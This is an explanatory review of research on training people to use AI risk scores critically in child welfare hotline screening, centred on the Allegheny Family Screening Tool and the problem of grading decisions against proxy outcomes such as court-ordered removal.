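# Training Towards Critical Use of AI Predictions in Child Welfare Screening

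## What problem was the training meant to solve?

Anna Kawakami, Luke Guerdan, Kenneth Holstein and six co-authors presented *Training Towards Critical Use* at the 2023 ACM Collective Intelligence Conference in Delft. The paper is about how people can learn to work with an AI model's predictions in jobs where nobody can be certain, even afterwards, what the right decision was. Researchers usually count a person's use of AI as good when the person follows correct predictions and overrides wrong ones. The paper's central claim is that this test fails in fields such as social work, criminal justice and healthcare, because the recorded outcome often differs from what the decision-maker was trying to achieve. Kawakami and colleagues propose judging instead whether people weigh each prediction against information they have and the model lacks, which they call critical use. In a randomized online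 experiment, novices who practised on child maltreatment cases came to disagree with the model's predictions in ways that resembled experienced workers' disagreements.

The cases come from child welfare screening. When someone in the United States reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, hotline workers decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator, or "screen out" the report, which means closing it without an investigation. Wrongly screening out a report can leave a child in danger, and wrongly screening one in puts a family through an unnecessary state investigation. Since August 2016, hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have made this decision with a computed risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), the first tool of its kind in child welfare.

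### From the call to the decision

A report begins when someone outside the agency, such as a teacher or a relative, phones the hotline, according to *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), which draws on the researchers' time in the county's office. The call screener records what happened, who the child is, who allegedly did the harm and who else is in the household. The written account of what the caller reported is called the case narrative. The screener and the supervisor can read it, but its text is not an input to the model. The model's only input about the allegation is a category from a fixed list, such as "Caregiver Substance Abuse" or "Parent/Child Conflict", and the model did not have even that until 2018.

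Next, the screener checks the caller's information against official data, adds any relevant people the caller left out, and looks up the names in the county's Data Warehouse, which joins records from many public services. Once the entries are complete, the screener runs the AFST and gets a number from 1 to 20, according to a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The screener then recommends screening the report in or out.

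A supervisor makes the final decision after seeing the report, the recommendation and the score. The supervisor may disagree with either the screener or the tool, and can send the report back if it has too little information. If the supervisor screens the report in, a caseworker takes over. The caseworker never sees the score, so it cannot influence the investigation or a later decision to remove the child. The office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day.

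The county must investigate allegations of abuse, including physical and sexual abuse (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). It may dismiss the remaining reports, known as general protective service referrals, which concern a risk of harm. The AFST supports decisions on these referrals.

The county treats very high and very low scores differently from those in the middle, and its rules have changed over time. At the time of the 2022 study, a score of 18 or higher was a "mandatory screen-in", though a supervisor could override it and screen the family out. By April 2024 the county was using two "protocols". If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number, and the software sets the decision to screen-in by default. If the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are at least seven years old, the screener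 sees a low-risk notice and the default is screen-out. Supervisors may overturn either default, and the county reports that they do so regularly. Scores from 13 to 17 are therefore the only ones that screeners always see as a number.

### What the score predicts

The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, using 800 pieces of administrative data available when each referral came in. Earlier referrals, a victim's recent time on juvenile probation, a record of substance abuse treatment, and a larger number of parents or alleged perpetrators in the report all raise the score. Infants and toddlers raise it more than teenagers do. Some weights are counterintuitive. For example, a larger number of children lowers the score in the version described in the 2022 study. The inputs included public welfare records until November 2018.

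A model's predictive target is the recorded outcome that developers train it to predict. The AFST's target is a judge's order, within two years of the report, to remove the child from home. Version 1 had a second target, whether anyone would refer the child again. The county dropped it, reasoning that it allowed a high score to reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) dates Version 2 to December 2018. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) lists the target outcomes and the predictors among Version 2's major changes.

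Hotline staff care whether a child is being harmed or soon will be. No database records this, so the developers used court-ordered removal as a proxy, a measurable substitute for it. Harm and removal can each happen without the other. A child can suffer for years without any court hearing about it, and a removal depends partly on what the agency itself does. One screener in the 2022 study said of the agency's staff, "we're the only ones that can remove the children."

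The distinction is easy to lose. On the county's public web page, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the score estimates the likelihood that a child will experience "harm within two years", which is the thing the proxy stands for and not the thing the model predicts. (The same page described the tool as in use at the end of October 2026, ten years after its launch. Los Angeles County and several counties in Colorado had taken up similar tools by 2024.)

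The choice of proxy matters most when someone wants to grade a decision. Suppose a family scores 19, the supervisor overrides the tool and screens the report out, and two years later the child is still at home. Anyone who uses removal as the ground truth, the outcome treated as the correct answer, will conclude that the supervisor was right and the model wrong. But the child may have gone without proper care the whole time, without anyone checking. Or suppose a court orders a removal after twenty months because a parent began using drugs long after the call. The supervisor's decision would then be graded as a mistake, although there may have been no danger on the day of the call.

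In making its case for the tool, the county reports that before 2016 staff sent investigators to nearly half of the lowest-risk families and closed a quarter of the highest-risk reports without a visit. "Risk" here is presumably risk as the model would have scored it. If so, staff often departed from the model's target, but showing that they were wrong to do so requires a further argument.

### What screeners did with the score

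Most earlier research on the AFST relied on records of past decisions and could only guess at how workers made them. For the 2022 field study, Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours with nine call screeners and four supervisors, over two visits within two weeks. They sat beside the workers as an apprentice would and asked them to think aloud. They saw screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool, and saw two supervisors make 14 decisions. They also interviewed all thirteen workers. They drew 1,529 codes from the notes and transcripts and grouped them in stages into four broad themes. The study covered only thirteen people in one office and 21 observed decisions, so it cannot establish how common a practice is, but it can show how the work is done.

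The workers' reliance on the AI's prediction, meaning the extent to which their decisions followed it, depended largely on what they had heard on the phone. Parents in a custody fight may report each other repeatedly, and since each report raises the score, a family can end up near the top of the scale without any sign that the child is in danger. Screeners who recognised such "retaliation reports" discounted the score. Workers also overrode the tool when a father's records appeared to have raised the score, because the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. They screened in another report despite its low score because the caller had described something worrying about a visiting relative, of whom the model had no record.

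Facts like these are called unobservables because they are not among the model's inputs, though they bear on the decision and may be plain to the screener on the phone. Kawakami and colleagues report the reasons workers gave for their overrides but no later check on the families, which doesn't establish whether the workers used such facts well.

Workers' reliance on the tool also depended on their beliefs about it, which they had formed themselves. Screeners made a game of guessing the score before it appeared, and they often guessed well. Some ran the tool twice, with and without a particular family member, to see how much the score changed. They had correctly noticed that repeated referrals and young victims raised scores. But many also thought that reports with more people always scored higher, which is wrong when the extra people are children. One screener told the researchers that allegations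 had no effect, then watched a score rise after new allegations were entered. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs, and another worker compared using the tool to "religious faith".

Workers also faced pressure within the office. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory screen-ins. No one knew of a fixed limit, but several workers felt they had sometimes exceeded one. Each override required a written justification, which workers found tedious and suspected nobody used. Some admitted to going along with a high score against their own judgment. Caseworkers pushed in the other direction, complaining about investigations they thought were unnecessary. These pressures make agreement with the AI a poor measure of trust in it, since a worker may follow the score to avoid scrutiny or paperwork.

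Finally, workers took into account that they wanted to know whether the child was safe now, while the score concerned a court order up to two years away. Several said the tool therefore played little part in their decisions, and a few said it played none. These self-reports deserve some suspicion. One worker had told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation, but then, under observation, switched from screen-out to screen-in after seeing a high score that was still below the mandatory threshold.

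Workers most welcomed the score when they were undecided. They found it least useful in the middle of the range, from about 10 to 14, where they could not tell what it was supposed to add and generally disregarded it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), a later study, used a different method, analysing verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, and found much the same pattern. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored the rest. When they disagreed with a score, they criticised it for relying on history and lacking context. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, but Wildeman found no objection to algorithms in principle.

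### Why this called for training

Two of the field study's findings led to the training work. The first was that workers had been given almost no chance to learn about the tool. They remembered some instruction, years earlier, in how to run it and view the result, but few could recall anyone in authority telling them which data it used or how much each item counted. The county had published documentation of the model on the web but deliberately explained little to its staff, because the tool's designers and administrators feared that staff who understood the model would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. It's doubtful that this worked. One worker, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, described holding back when entering allegations to avoid raising it unfairly. Because workers had limited information, they acted on folk theories about the tool and had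 little confidence in it.

The other finding was a mismatch between the near-term safety that screeners assess and the long-term proxies that the model predicts. The designers intended this difference. Screeners naturally focus on the allegation in front of them, and the two-year forecast was supposed to add what they might overlook. Some workers rejected the idea because they did not think a screening decision should depend on distant risk. Others were willing to consider it but had not been told how. If a call revealed nothing alarming and the score was 17, for example, they did not know whether the score was a reason to investigate that day, a reason to offer the family help, or no reason to act.

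*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022) built on these two findings. This short workshop paper had eleven authors, from Carnegie Mellon University and the Toyota Research Institute, including all nine who wrote the 2023 paper. They argued that much research on explainable AI tries to convey information about a model instantly and with little effort from the user, while some things take practice to learn. They sketched two exercises. In one, a worker makes decisions on real past cases with the AI's prediction alongside, at no risk to any family, and gets immediate feedback. In the other, a worker guesses the AI's score and then sees how close the guess was, much as the screeners had been doing for fun.

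The guessing exercise needs only the model's output as its answer key. The decision exercise is harder to set up because someone has to choose which decisions the feedback will treat as correct. Existing measures of how well workers decided with the tool used the tool's own predictive target as the standard. Kawakami and colleagues objected that this assumes workers should learn to act as the system would. A trainee who practised with removals as the answer key might well get better at forecasting court orders, which some Allegheny County screeners had never regarded as their job. Kawakami and colleagues expected that working with screeners on the exercises would expose a need for fundamentally different tools, and they did not plan to build finished training for the AFST.

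## What does critical use mean, and how can it be judged without a correct answer?

Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions avoid having to choose what counts as a correct answer by using cases with known outcomes. Participants see each case with the AI's prediction, and the experimenter compares their decisions with the outcomes. This usual test of "appropriate reliance" sorts each decision into one of four categories.

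| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the AI | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Person overrides the AI | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

"Right" and "wrong" here depend on the ground truth, or label. The table is a valid way to grade the person only if that label matches both what the model predicts and what the person is trying to achieve, as Guerdan, Holstein and Wu argue in *Under-reliance or misalignment?* (2022). Some laboratory tasks meet this condition. When participants estimate the sale price of a house or the nutrients in a meal, they are estimating the same number as the model, and the experimenter can look it up.

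Pretrial detention does not pass this test. A model that predicts re-arrest gives young defendants high risk scores because youth is correlated with re-arrest. Judges sometimes release these defendants anyway because they consider young people less culpable. If the defendant is later re-arrested, the table counts the release as under-reliance, even if the judge expected the re-arrest and thought other considerations mattered more.

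### A worked example

In an invented example, a hotline receives 100 referrals with the same high score, and the tool recommends screening them all in. Courts order removals in 40 of the families within two years. In 25 families, 15 of which are among those 40, a child is in immediate danger on the day of the call. A worker whose goal is to identify children in immediate danger screens in exactly those 25 families and so meets that goal perfectly.

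| Worker's decision | Removal within two years | No removal |
|---|---|---|
| Screens in 25 families, all with a child in immediate danger | 15 | 10 |
| Screens out 75 families, none with a child in immediate danger | 25 | 50 |

Judged by the removal label, the worker is right about 15 of the families screened in and 50 of those screened out, or 65% of the total. The 25 removals among the screened-out families count as under-reliance, and the 10 screened-in families without a removal count as over-reliance. An agency that saw only these figures might retrain the worker.

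Suppose a colleague could foresee every court order and screened in those 40 families. The colleague would score 100% but send no investigator to ten families with a child in immediate danger.

Whether the worker appears to over-rely or under-rely on the tool also depends on what the tool recommends. If the same 100 families had scored low and the tool had recommended screening them all out, 65% of the worker's decisions would still be correct, but the ten families would now count as under-reliance and the 25 as over-reliance. Guerdan and colleagues warn about cases like these ten, in which a person detects the real problem, the proxy misses it, and the researcher concludes that the person should have trusted the AI more.

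All 100 families have the same score, so the worker must have used something else to tell them apart, such as the caller's account.

### What critical use asks of a person

Kawakami and colleagues describe critical use as a "process-oriented notion of appropriate reliance", centred on a person's ability to "situate AI predictions against knowledge that is uniquely available to them" and not to the model. To do this, a screener needs some idea of what information went into the score, and has to notice which relevant facts were left out and decide whether they make the score more or less believable for this family.

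Suppose two screeners each close a report that scored 19. One has recognised retaliation reports from a custody fight and knows how these affect the score. The other is tired of high scores and has stopped looking at them. Only the first screener has used the prediction critically, but both decisions fall in the same cell of the two-by-two table, whatever happens to the family later.

A screener can use a score critically and still agree with it. If a caller describes something that supports a high score and the screener follows the score for that reason, the screener has weighed it against outside knowledge. A screener who overrides every score skips that comparison.

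### Five ways a recorded outcome can mislead

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) argues that mismatched labels are too serious a problem for researchers to keep the usual test and just choose labels more carefully. (Two of its four authors, Guerdan and Holstein, also worked on the critical use paper.) It uses Y* for the outcome that decision-makers care about and Y for the recorded proxy. It calls systematic differences between the two "target variable bias", which has five sources.

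The worked example, where Y is removal and Y* is immediate danger, illustrates outcome measurement error, which can affect any task. The other four arise only when the decision can change the outcome, as in child welfare, lending and medicine.

Intervention effects occur when a decision prevents the outcome the model predicts. If an investigator connects a family with help and the child stays safely at home, the record shows a worrying history and a good outcome. A model trained on many such records will underestimate the risk to the families who benefit most from an investigation. A worker who screens in a similar family despite a low score may then appear to under-rely on the tool.

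Selective labels are outcomes observed only after one of the possible decisions. For example, a court can see whether a released defendant is re-arrested, but not whether a detained defendant would have been if released. Guerdan and colleagues give a child welfare example, foster care placement, which agencies observe only for the cases they screen in.

Selection bias arises when earlier decisions varied with people's characteristics. If judges seldom released members of some group, the records contain few outcomes for that group, and the model will predict its outcomes less accurately.

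Confounding occurs when a fact missing from the data influenced both the past decision and the outcome. For instance, a caller's description of a violent relative might have led the screener to investigate and also made a removal more likely. Without a record of the relative, an analyst cannot fully separate the effect of the investigation from the effect of the danger the relative posed.

Confounding makes screeners' decisions harder to evaluate. Screeners at a hotline can correct a model's score using knowledge the model lacks, but the same kind of knowledge also influenced past decisions without being recorded in the data. This problem doesn't arise when participants count jellybeans in a photograph. Noticing something the model missed only helps them, because their answers don't change the number of beans.

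Better prediction will not remove these biases. Guerdan and colleagues divide model building into two steps. In the first, developers decide how to estimate Y* from what they have on record, and most assume that Y* = Y. In the second, they train a model to predict that estimate from the available inputs. They can test the second step on held-out data, but they can't test the first because nobody has records of Y*.

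The paper recommends indirect checks instead. Developers can train a model on one proxy and check how well its predictions match other proxies, such as hospitalisations or substantiated allegations of abuse. They can also apply the "Oracle Test", which Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues proposed in a study of maltreatment hotline screening. In this test, they consider what would still worry people if a model predicted the proxy perfectly. The colleague who foresaw all 40 removals is such an oracle, and the ten uninvestigated families are the remaining worry.

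Few experiments have examined any of this. Guerdan and colleagues extended an existing literature review to cover 2022 and compared the designs of 72 experiments with their list of biases. In 66 of them, the researchers assumed that the proxy was the real goal, that the person and the model had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. The other six examined complications such as information that only the participants had. No experiment varied how decisions affect outcomes, or varied several biases together. Nor had anyone tested how to tell justified scepticism about a misaligned model from aversion to algorithms. An agency needs to make that distinction when its staff keep overriding a tool.

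Researchers who still grade against a correct answer have not agreed on how to do it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, selected from 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. The review found three views of what the term means and no consensus on the metrics. Twenty of the experiments used novices. Twenty used a sequential procedure, in which participants typically judge a case alone, see the AI's advice and then decide again, so that researchers can count moves towards good and bad advice. The interventions tested improved appropriate reliance in seven studies and worsened it in five. Because the review included only studies with objective metrics, it cannot show how many researchers evaluate people's reasoning instead.

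### Can a process be good when nobody knows the answer?

A second worker in the invented example also screens in 25 of the 100 families. This worker listens just as carefully and explains each decision just as well, but only five of the 25 families have a child in immediate danger. Both workers weighed the score against information the model didn't have. We can tell that the first was perceptive and the second confidently mistaken only because the example specifies which children were in danger. At a real hotline, an evaluator who looked only at their reasoning might praise both.

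Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) give this objection a formal basis in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They too reject the usual definition of appropriate reliance, but their remedy is to specify the decision problem more fully. A researcher must state which facts determine success, how the cases and the information about them arise, what the person can see, which actions are possible, and how many points each action earns in each situation. The researcher can then calculate the score a perfectly rational person would achieve with the same information and use it as the benchmark.

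Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)

This lets them separate two errors that the two-by-two table combines. In another invented case, a worker and the AI disagree on 100 decisions, and the AI is right in 70. Always following the AI would therefore give 70 correct decisions, but a perfectly rational person could use the available information to get all 100 right.

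The worker follows the AI 60 times, 50 of them correctly, and overrides it 40 times, 20 of them correctly. That makes 70 correct decisions, the same number as always following the AI would give. A person who followed the AI equally often but chose the occasions perfectly would get 90 right. The worker therefore missed 30 possible correct decisions, ten by following the AI too seldom, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 20 by choosing the wrong occasions to follow it, which they call discrimination loss.

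Training in critical use is largely meant to reduce discrimination loss, since it teaches people which predictions to doubt. Calculating that loss requires the correct answers, or at least their probabilities, as well as the person's own judgment from before they saw the advice. Allegheny County's screeners make their recommendation after running the tool, so the recommendation alone does not show their earlier judgment.

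This objection is strong, but it doesn't support using removal as the correct answer. An agency can use the points in Guo and colleagues' framework to reward whatever it values, including finding children in immediate danger and sparing families needless investigations, but it has to say what it values.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on AI for clinicians, argues that trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task are often the wrong things to measure. Clinicians may follow one part of a recommendation and ignore the rest, and the AI's task may be only a small part of what they are trying to do. In a typical experiment, a doctor who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis is counted as misled. In a hospital, that diagnosis might prompt the doctor to order a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient. Sivaraman and colleagues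 would still use reliance measures where they fit, but would interpret them in the context of the clinician's wider work. This is a good argument for measuring better outcomes, but it doesn't show how to judge a process without outcomes, because the extra test is valuable only if it helps the patient.

Benk and Sokol (2026) respond directly to Guo and colleagues in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They distinguish "small-world" problems, in which the options, possible outcomes and goals are all known, from "large-world" problems, in which some of these are unknown or unknowable. They imagine a hiker in fog who asks an AI which of two paths to take. The AI correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and suffers a head injury. Knowing that the AI was right about the distance is little help in judging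 the hiker's decision, since waiting or turning back may have been better. Benk and Sokol argue that Guo and colleagues' framework works only once someone has defined the problem, and that defining it is most of the difficulty in large-world problems.

Child welfare screening seems to involve both questions of fact and value judgments. Whether a child is in danger tonight is a matter of fact, even if nobody at the hotline can be sure of it. It is a value judgment how many needless investigations are worth one child found in danger, and whether a risk two years away should count at all, which the county's own screeners disagreed about. Until someone settles those questions, there are no agreed scores for calculating a benchmark.

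Benk and Sokol concede that moving beyond outcomes is "inherently difficult". They would judge a decision by how well its structure represents the person's goals and by whether the person chose a suitable strategy, but they admit that most people might find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. They attribute the difficulty to a psychological pull towards outcomes. The example of the two workers with equally good explanations suggests that the difficulty is more than psychological, because people also use outcomes to find out that a plausible way of reasoning doesn't work. Guerdan and colleagues want researchers to assess how people weigh the relevant factors and whether they follow fair procedures, and also to check the results against several proxies instead of one.

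An evaluator can find some faults in a screener's reasoning before the outcome is known. If a screener discounts a score because the father is in jail, a supervisor can check whether he is in jail and whether the model's inputs included his records. A screener who discounts a high score because the household has many children is relying on a false belief about how the tool works, whatever happens to the family. Evaluators can identify false premises this way, but they can't determine how much weight a true premise deserves. For example, a custody fight is a reason to doubt a score of 19, but a parent in a custody fight may also be reporting real abuse.

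## How did the training experiment work, and what did it find?

People who train screeners face this problem early, because they can't give feedback on a practice decision without some idea of what a good decision would have been. In their 2022 workshop paper, Kawakami and colleagues proposed that researchers decide what trainees need to learn before designing exercises.

### Designing the training backwards

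Kawakami and colleagues took the idea from the learning sciences. In Grant Wiggins and Jay McTighe's "backward design", a teacher first decides what students should be able to do, then how to check that they can do it, and only then what to teach. Kawakami's team thought that researchers in explainable AI often worked in the opposite order, inventing a way to explain a model and then testing whether it was useful to anyone.

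One learning objective for screeners was "the ability to identify cases where a model may be more or less reliable". The next step is to ask screeners how they would behave differently if they had this ability, and turn the answers into a measure. Researchers and screeners then design an exercise together, see how people do on it, and use the results to revise the exercise, the measure or the objective. Screeners take part from the beginning because people in an agency may disagree about what good use of the tool is. A manager might want screeners to give weight to the two-year forecast, while a screener might want to learn when to ignore it.

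This order of work makes a designer less likely to adopt the model's own target as the standard for correct answers without noticing. But nobody can observe understanding directly, and Kawakami and colleagues describe their learning measures as proxies too. A trainee without that understanding might still override the AI in all the right cases because they distrust high scores in general.

### What screeners wanted to know

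For *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County about ten possible additions or changes to the AFST, to find out what help screeners would want. The interviews took place during the same two visits as the field study. Not everyone saw every idea, so the counts are small.

| Idea | Workers asked | Expected it to help |
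|---|---|---|
| Choose which people or facts go into the score | 8 | 8 |
| See factors behind the score that the worker may have missed | 7 | 6 |
| See which factors the AI did and did not consider | 8 | 6 |
| See the outcomes of similar past cases | 9 | 6 |
| Get feedback on one's own past decisions | 6 | 4 |

Workers liked the ideas that would let them compare their own reasons with the tool's inputs, but they wanted more than a list of those inputs. For example, the researchers' sketches listed the fact that this was the mother's fourth referral. One screener wanted to know what was in the earlier reports, since all four might concern the same incident.

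The workers disagreed about whether feedback on past decisions would be useful. One supervisor had no interest in what happened to a case after it left the call centre. A screener kept a list of cases to look up out of curiosity, but said the outcomes didn't affect later decisions because so much else had influenced those outcomes. Both feared that managers would use the feedback to monitor them, although the researchers had asked them to imagine that nobody else would see it. Other workers hoped it would reveal their mistakes and biases. One wanted to see how often supervisors' final decisions matched the screener's recommendations. An agency could provide that feedback without knowing what happened to the family.

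The researchers also showed workers a grading scheme based on placements (removals from home) and repeat referrals. One screener said that placement is usually the "harshest thing" the agency does and that staff investigate partly to avoid it, but thought it could be a good outcome for a child in a severe situation. A supervisor suggested counting only what happened within 90 days, because a later placement might follow from something nobody could have predicted, such as a single mother's death. This limit would bring the measure closer to the immediate safety that screeners try to judge. It still wouldn't show which screening decisions were correct, since a successful investigation can prevent a placement.

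The proposal to show similar past cases drew the sharpest objection, from a supervisor: "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." Another worker warned that staff might assume similar cases always end the same way, which would entrench existing biases. Practice on past cases also depends on the idea that screeners can learn something about one family from another. But part of the workers' complaint was that the tool would match families by their administrative records. One said the comparison's value would depend on how much they knew about the earlier case. A practice case that includes the caller's story would partly address that objection.

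Staff at a single office gave these reactions to sketches and spoken descriptions, and Kawakami and colleagues did not test whether any of the ideas improved decisions. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what workers would accept, and why, than of what would help them.

### Training with an answer key

Training is much easier to design when somebody knows the correct answers. MIT News describes an onboarding method from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including Hussein Mozannar, then a graduate student. The method introduces people to a model gradually so that they can, in Mozannar's words, "for themselves, see its weaknesses and strengths". They learn when its predictions are right and when they are wrong, and write down rules as they go. For example, someone working with an image classifier might notice that it fails on blurred photographs and write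 a rule to ignore it for those. The person still makes the final decision, so they have a chance to catch errors that never came up in training.

Trainers can teach people where a model goes wrong only if they know which of its predictions were wrong. For the AFST, they could determine this only by treating whether a child was removed from home as the correct answer, which would bring back the problem of teaching screeners to predict court orders.

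### Practice on maltreatment cases

In their 2023 randomized online experiment, Kawakami and colleagues tried to teach novices when to doubt an AI's predictions in child welfare screening, where there is no satisfactory answer key. They gave the novices "accelerated, low-stakes opportunities" to practise making screening decisions with the predictions. Novices could work through cases faster than a hotline would supply them, and a poor decision could not harm a family.

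Kawakami and colleagues found that practice made the novices' disagreements with the AI more like those of experienced workers. Participants' explanations of their decisions showed that they had used the case narratives, which the model did not have, to learn when to rely on its predictions.

The paper's abstract gives no numbers for these findings. It also leaves out the number of participants, the randomized conditions, the source of the cases, what each screen showed and whether participants received feedback. It does not describe the measures used before and after practice, the size and uncertainty of the effects, how the researchers built the benchmark from experienced workers, any null results or the study's limitations.

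Random assignment can show that practice caused the change only if some participants did not practise, or practised differently. If participants received feedback, what they learned depends on what counted as correct. If they received none, they must have learned from the cases themselves, perhaps by repeatedly noticing that a score did not fit the case they had just read.

The way the researchers compared novices with experienced workers also matters, because a match in how often the two groups disagree with the AI is weak evidence that novices have learned which predictions to doubt. Suppose, in an invented example, that experienced workers override the AI in 30 of 100 cases, while novices override it in 10 before practice and 30 afterwards. The rates now match, but if the novices chose their 30 cases at random, only about 9 would be cases that the experienced workers also overrode. A match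 case by case, or across kinds of case, would be much better evidence.

The written explanations help because they give reasons for the disagreements. Participants who wrote about the narratives were at least attending to the right kind of information, which we couldn't learn just by comparing override rates. But people can decide on other grounds and then write a plausible explanation. A more direct test would give some participants the same cases with the narratives removed, or with an important detail changed, and see whether their decisions changed.

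Another possible explanation is that practice may mainly have taught the novices to read a report of maltreatment, since they were new to child welfare as well as to the AI. As their judgments became more like those of experienced workers, their disagreements with the AI would also have become more like experienced workers' disagreements, even if the novices had learned nothing about the model. This would still be a useful effect of training, but it would fall short of critical use, which requires a person to weigh the prediction itself against what the model lacks.

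### Does resembling an experienced worker mean deciding well?

Novices who learned to match experienced workers perfectly would still be only as good as those workers. Records from the Allegheny County hotline suggest that it would also matter which workers they matched.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, analysed 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019, excluding those on which staff had no discretion. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had started before the AFST was introduced, with 16 junior screeners, who started afterwards, and 49 temporary workers. Each senior screener had handled at least 300 referrals without the tool and 300 with it.

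For similar reports with the same score, senior screeners chose to investigate more often than junior screeners. The study's estimates imply a gap of about ten percentage points at the bottom of the AFST's scale and about four at the top. Junior screeners' decisions also followed the score more closely. Among otherwise similar reports, the chance of an investigation rose from the lowest score to the highest by about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and about 21 for junior screeners.

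A novice who became more like the senior screeners would therefore investigate more families, especially those with low scores. That might protect children the tool had missed, or it might put more parents through needless investigations. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good record of actual maltreatment and explicitly did not judge whether following the score more or less closely led to better decisions.

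Temporary workers followed the score about as loosely as senior screeners did, so looser agreement with it is not a reliable sign of expertise either. Cheng and Chouldechova could not test why, but they suggest that senior screeners may put more weight on their own judgment, while temporary workers may use the tool too seldom to rely on it. If they are right, long experience and unfamiliarity with the tool can produce the same pattern of disagreement, and researchers who measured only that pattern in a training experiment could confuse the two.

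Senior screeners may have investigated more partly because their callers described worse situations. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave more complex cases to more experienced screeners. The average scores were almost the same, 13.3 for senior screeners and 13.0 for the others, but the data did not include things such as the caller's tone of voice.

A fault in the AFST allowed something closer to a test of screeners' skill. Until February 2019, the software miscalculated some inputs, often entering zero when the true figure was higher. The resulting scores were more often too low than too high. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records. Analysts later recalculated the scores, so Cheng and Chouldechova could compare reports for which screeners had seen the same score, when that score was correct for some reports and wrong for others.

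When a displayed score was too low, screeners were about 12 percentage points more likely to investigate than when the same score was correct, after allowing for other differences between the reports. They had evidently found signs of risk that the faulty score left out. They were much less successful at correcting for scores that were too high, investigating at about the same rate as when the same score was correct, or slightly less often.

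Experience made no detectable difference to this correction. Among reports below the mandatory screen-in threshold, a score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by 14 percentage points for senior screeners, 15 for junior screeners and 14 for temporary workers. The result of the training experiment is therefore more believable in one respect, since learning to correct for missing information apparently does not take years. But resembling experienced workers is also less impressive, because inexperienced workers at the hotline could make the same correction. Screeners' decisions were measured against the AFST's own corrected score, so the finding shows that they recovered information the tool should have used, not that they judged the children's safety correctly.

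Novices who learn to decide like experienced workers could also pick up their biases. At almost every displayed score, screeners investigated reports about Black children more often than reports about white children. While the fault lasted, the gap at the same displayed score averaged 3.5 percentage points. It almost disappeared once Cheng and Chouldechova allowed for the errors, because the fault had made scores too high more often for white children. After the repair, the gap was 5.5 points, but it shrank to less than one when they allowed for the characteristics of the reports. They found no difference in this respect between senior and less experienced screeners. They caution that their analysis could understate the effect of race, since the AFST draws on historical records that may reproduce earlier bias. The findings give no particular reason to think novices would become more biased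 by imitating senior screeners, but they do not show that the senior screeners' decisions were fair.

### Separating the trainer from the tool

Researchers have a firmer standard in cancer diagnosis, because they can compare a trainee's answer with a diagnosis. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) uses this setting to distinguish two ways an AI can help a learner. During training, its predictions can help the learner form a first mental model of the task, a working idea of what to look for. During the task itself, the predictions provide information about the current case, which the learner can use to revise that model.

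*Tool and Trainer?* hypothesizes that learners who have AI assistance both during training and afterward will outperform those who have it only in training. It argues that the two kinds of help reinforce each other, because a learner who starts work with a more accurate mental model can better evaluate each new prediction. A prediction about a specific case can then challenge the learner's beliefs as well as add to them. The reasoning behind training for critical use is similar, but in cancer diagnosis researchers can check whether the learner was right to accept a prediction that challenged their beliefs.

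The same separation would help interpret the child welfare result. Researchers could have some novices practise with the AI's predictions and others practise the same cases without them, then give both groups new cases, some with predictions and some without. If both groups came to disagree with the AI as experienced workers do, the practice probably taught them about child welfare. If only the group that practised with predictions did, they probably learned something about the AI's predictions.

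The hotline's records allow a rough version of this comparison. Junior screeners, who learned the job with the score, agreed with it more closely than senior screeners, who learned the job before the tool existed. Learning with the score from the start could explain this difference, but the two groups also differed in their years of service and perhaps in the cases they received. Only random assignment could separate these explanations, and even then a hotline would have no diagnosis to grade the results against.

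### What practice cannot repair

A well-trained screener would still have to work with the AFST as it is. Workers in the design interviews complained that they had to include dead relatives, and others with no part in the child's life, when they ran the tool. A supervisor described a father who had gone to jail ten years earlier and had since become "a productive citizen", but the tool still used his old record. Another worker recalled a child with serious behavioural health problems whose score was low because the child had received treatment in another county. Training could teach screeners to allow for these problems, but they would have to do so every time such a family came up.

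This helps explain why all eight workers who saw the idea of changing the tool's inputs liked it. Some wanted safeguards, such as showing the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score, or requiring a written reason for each change. Kawakami and colleagues thought the idea was promising but warned that workers who could adjust the score freely might also remove information that would have usefully challenged their judgment. Building such a tool and checking that it worked would take substantial technical work.

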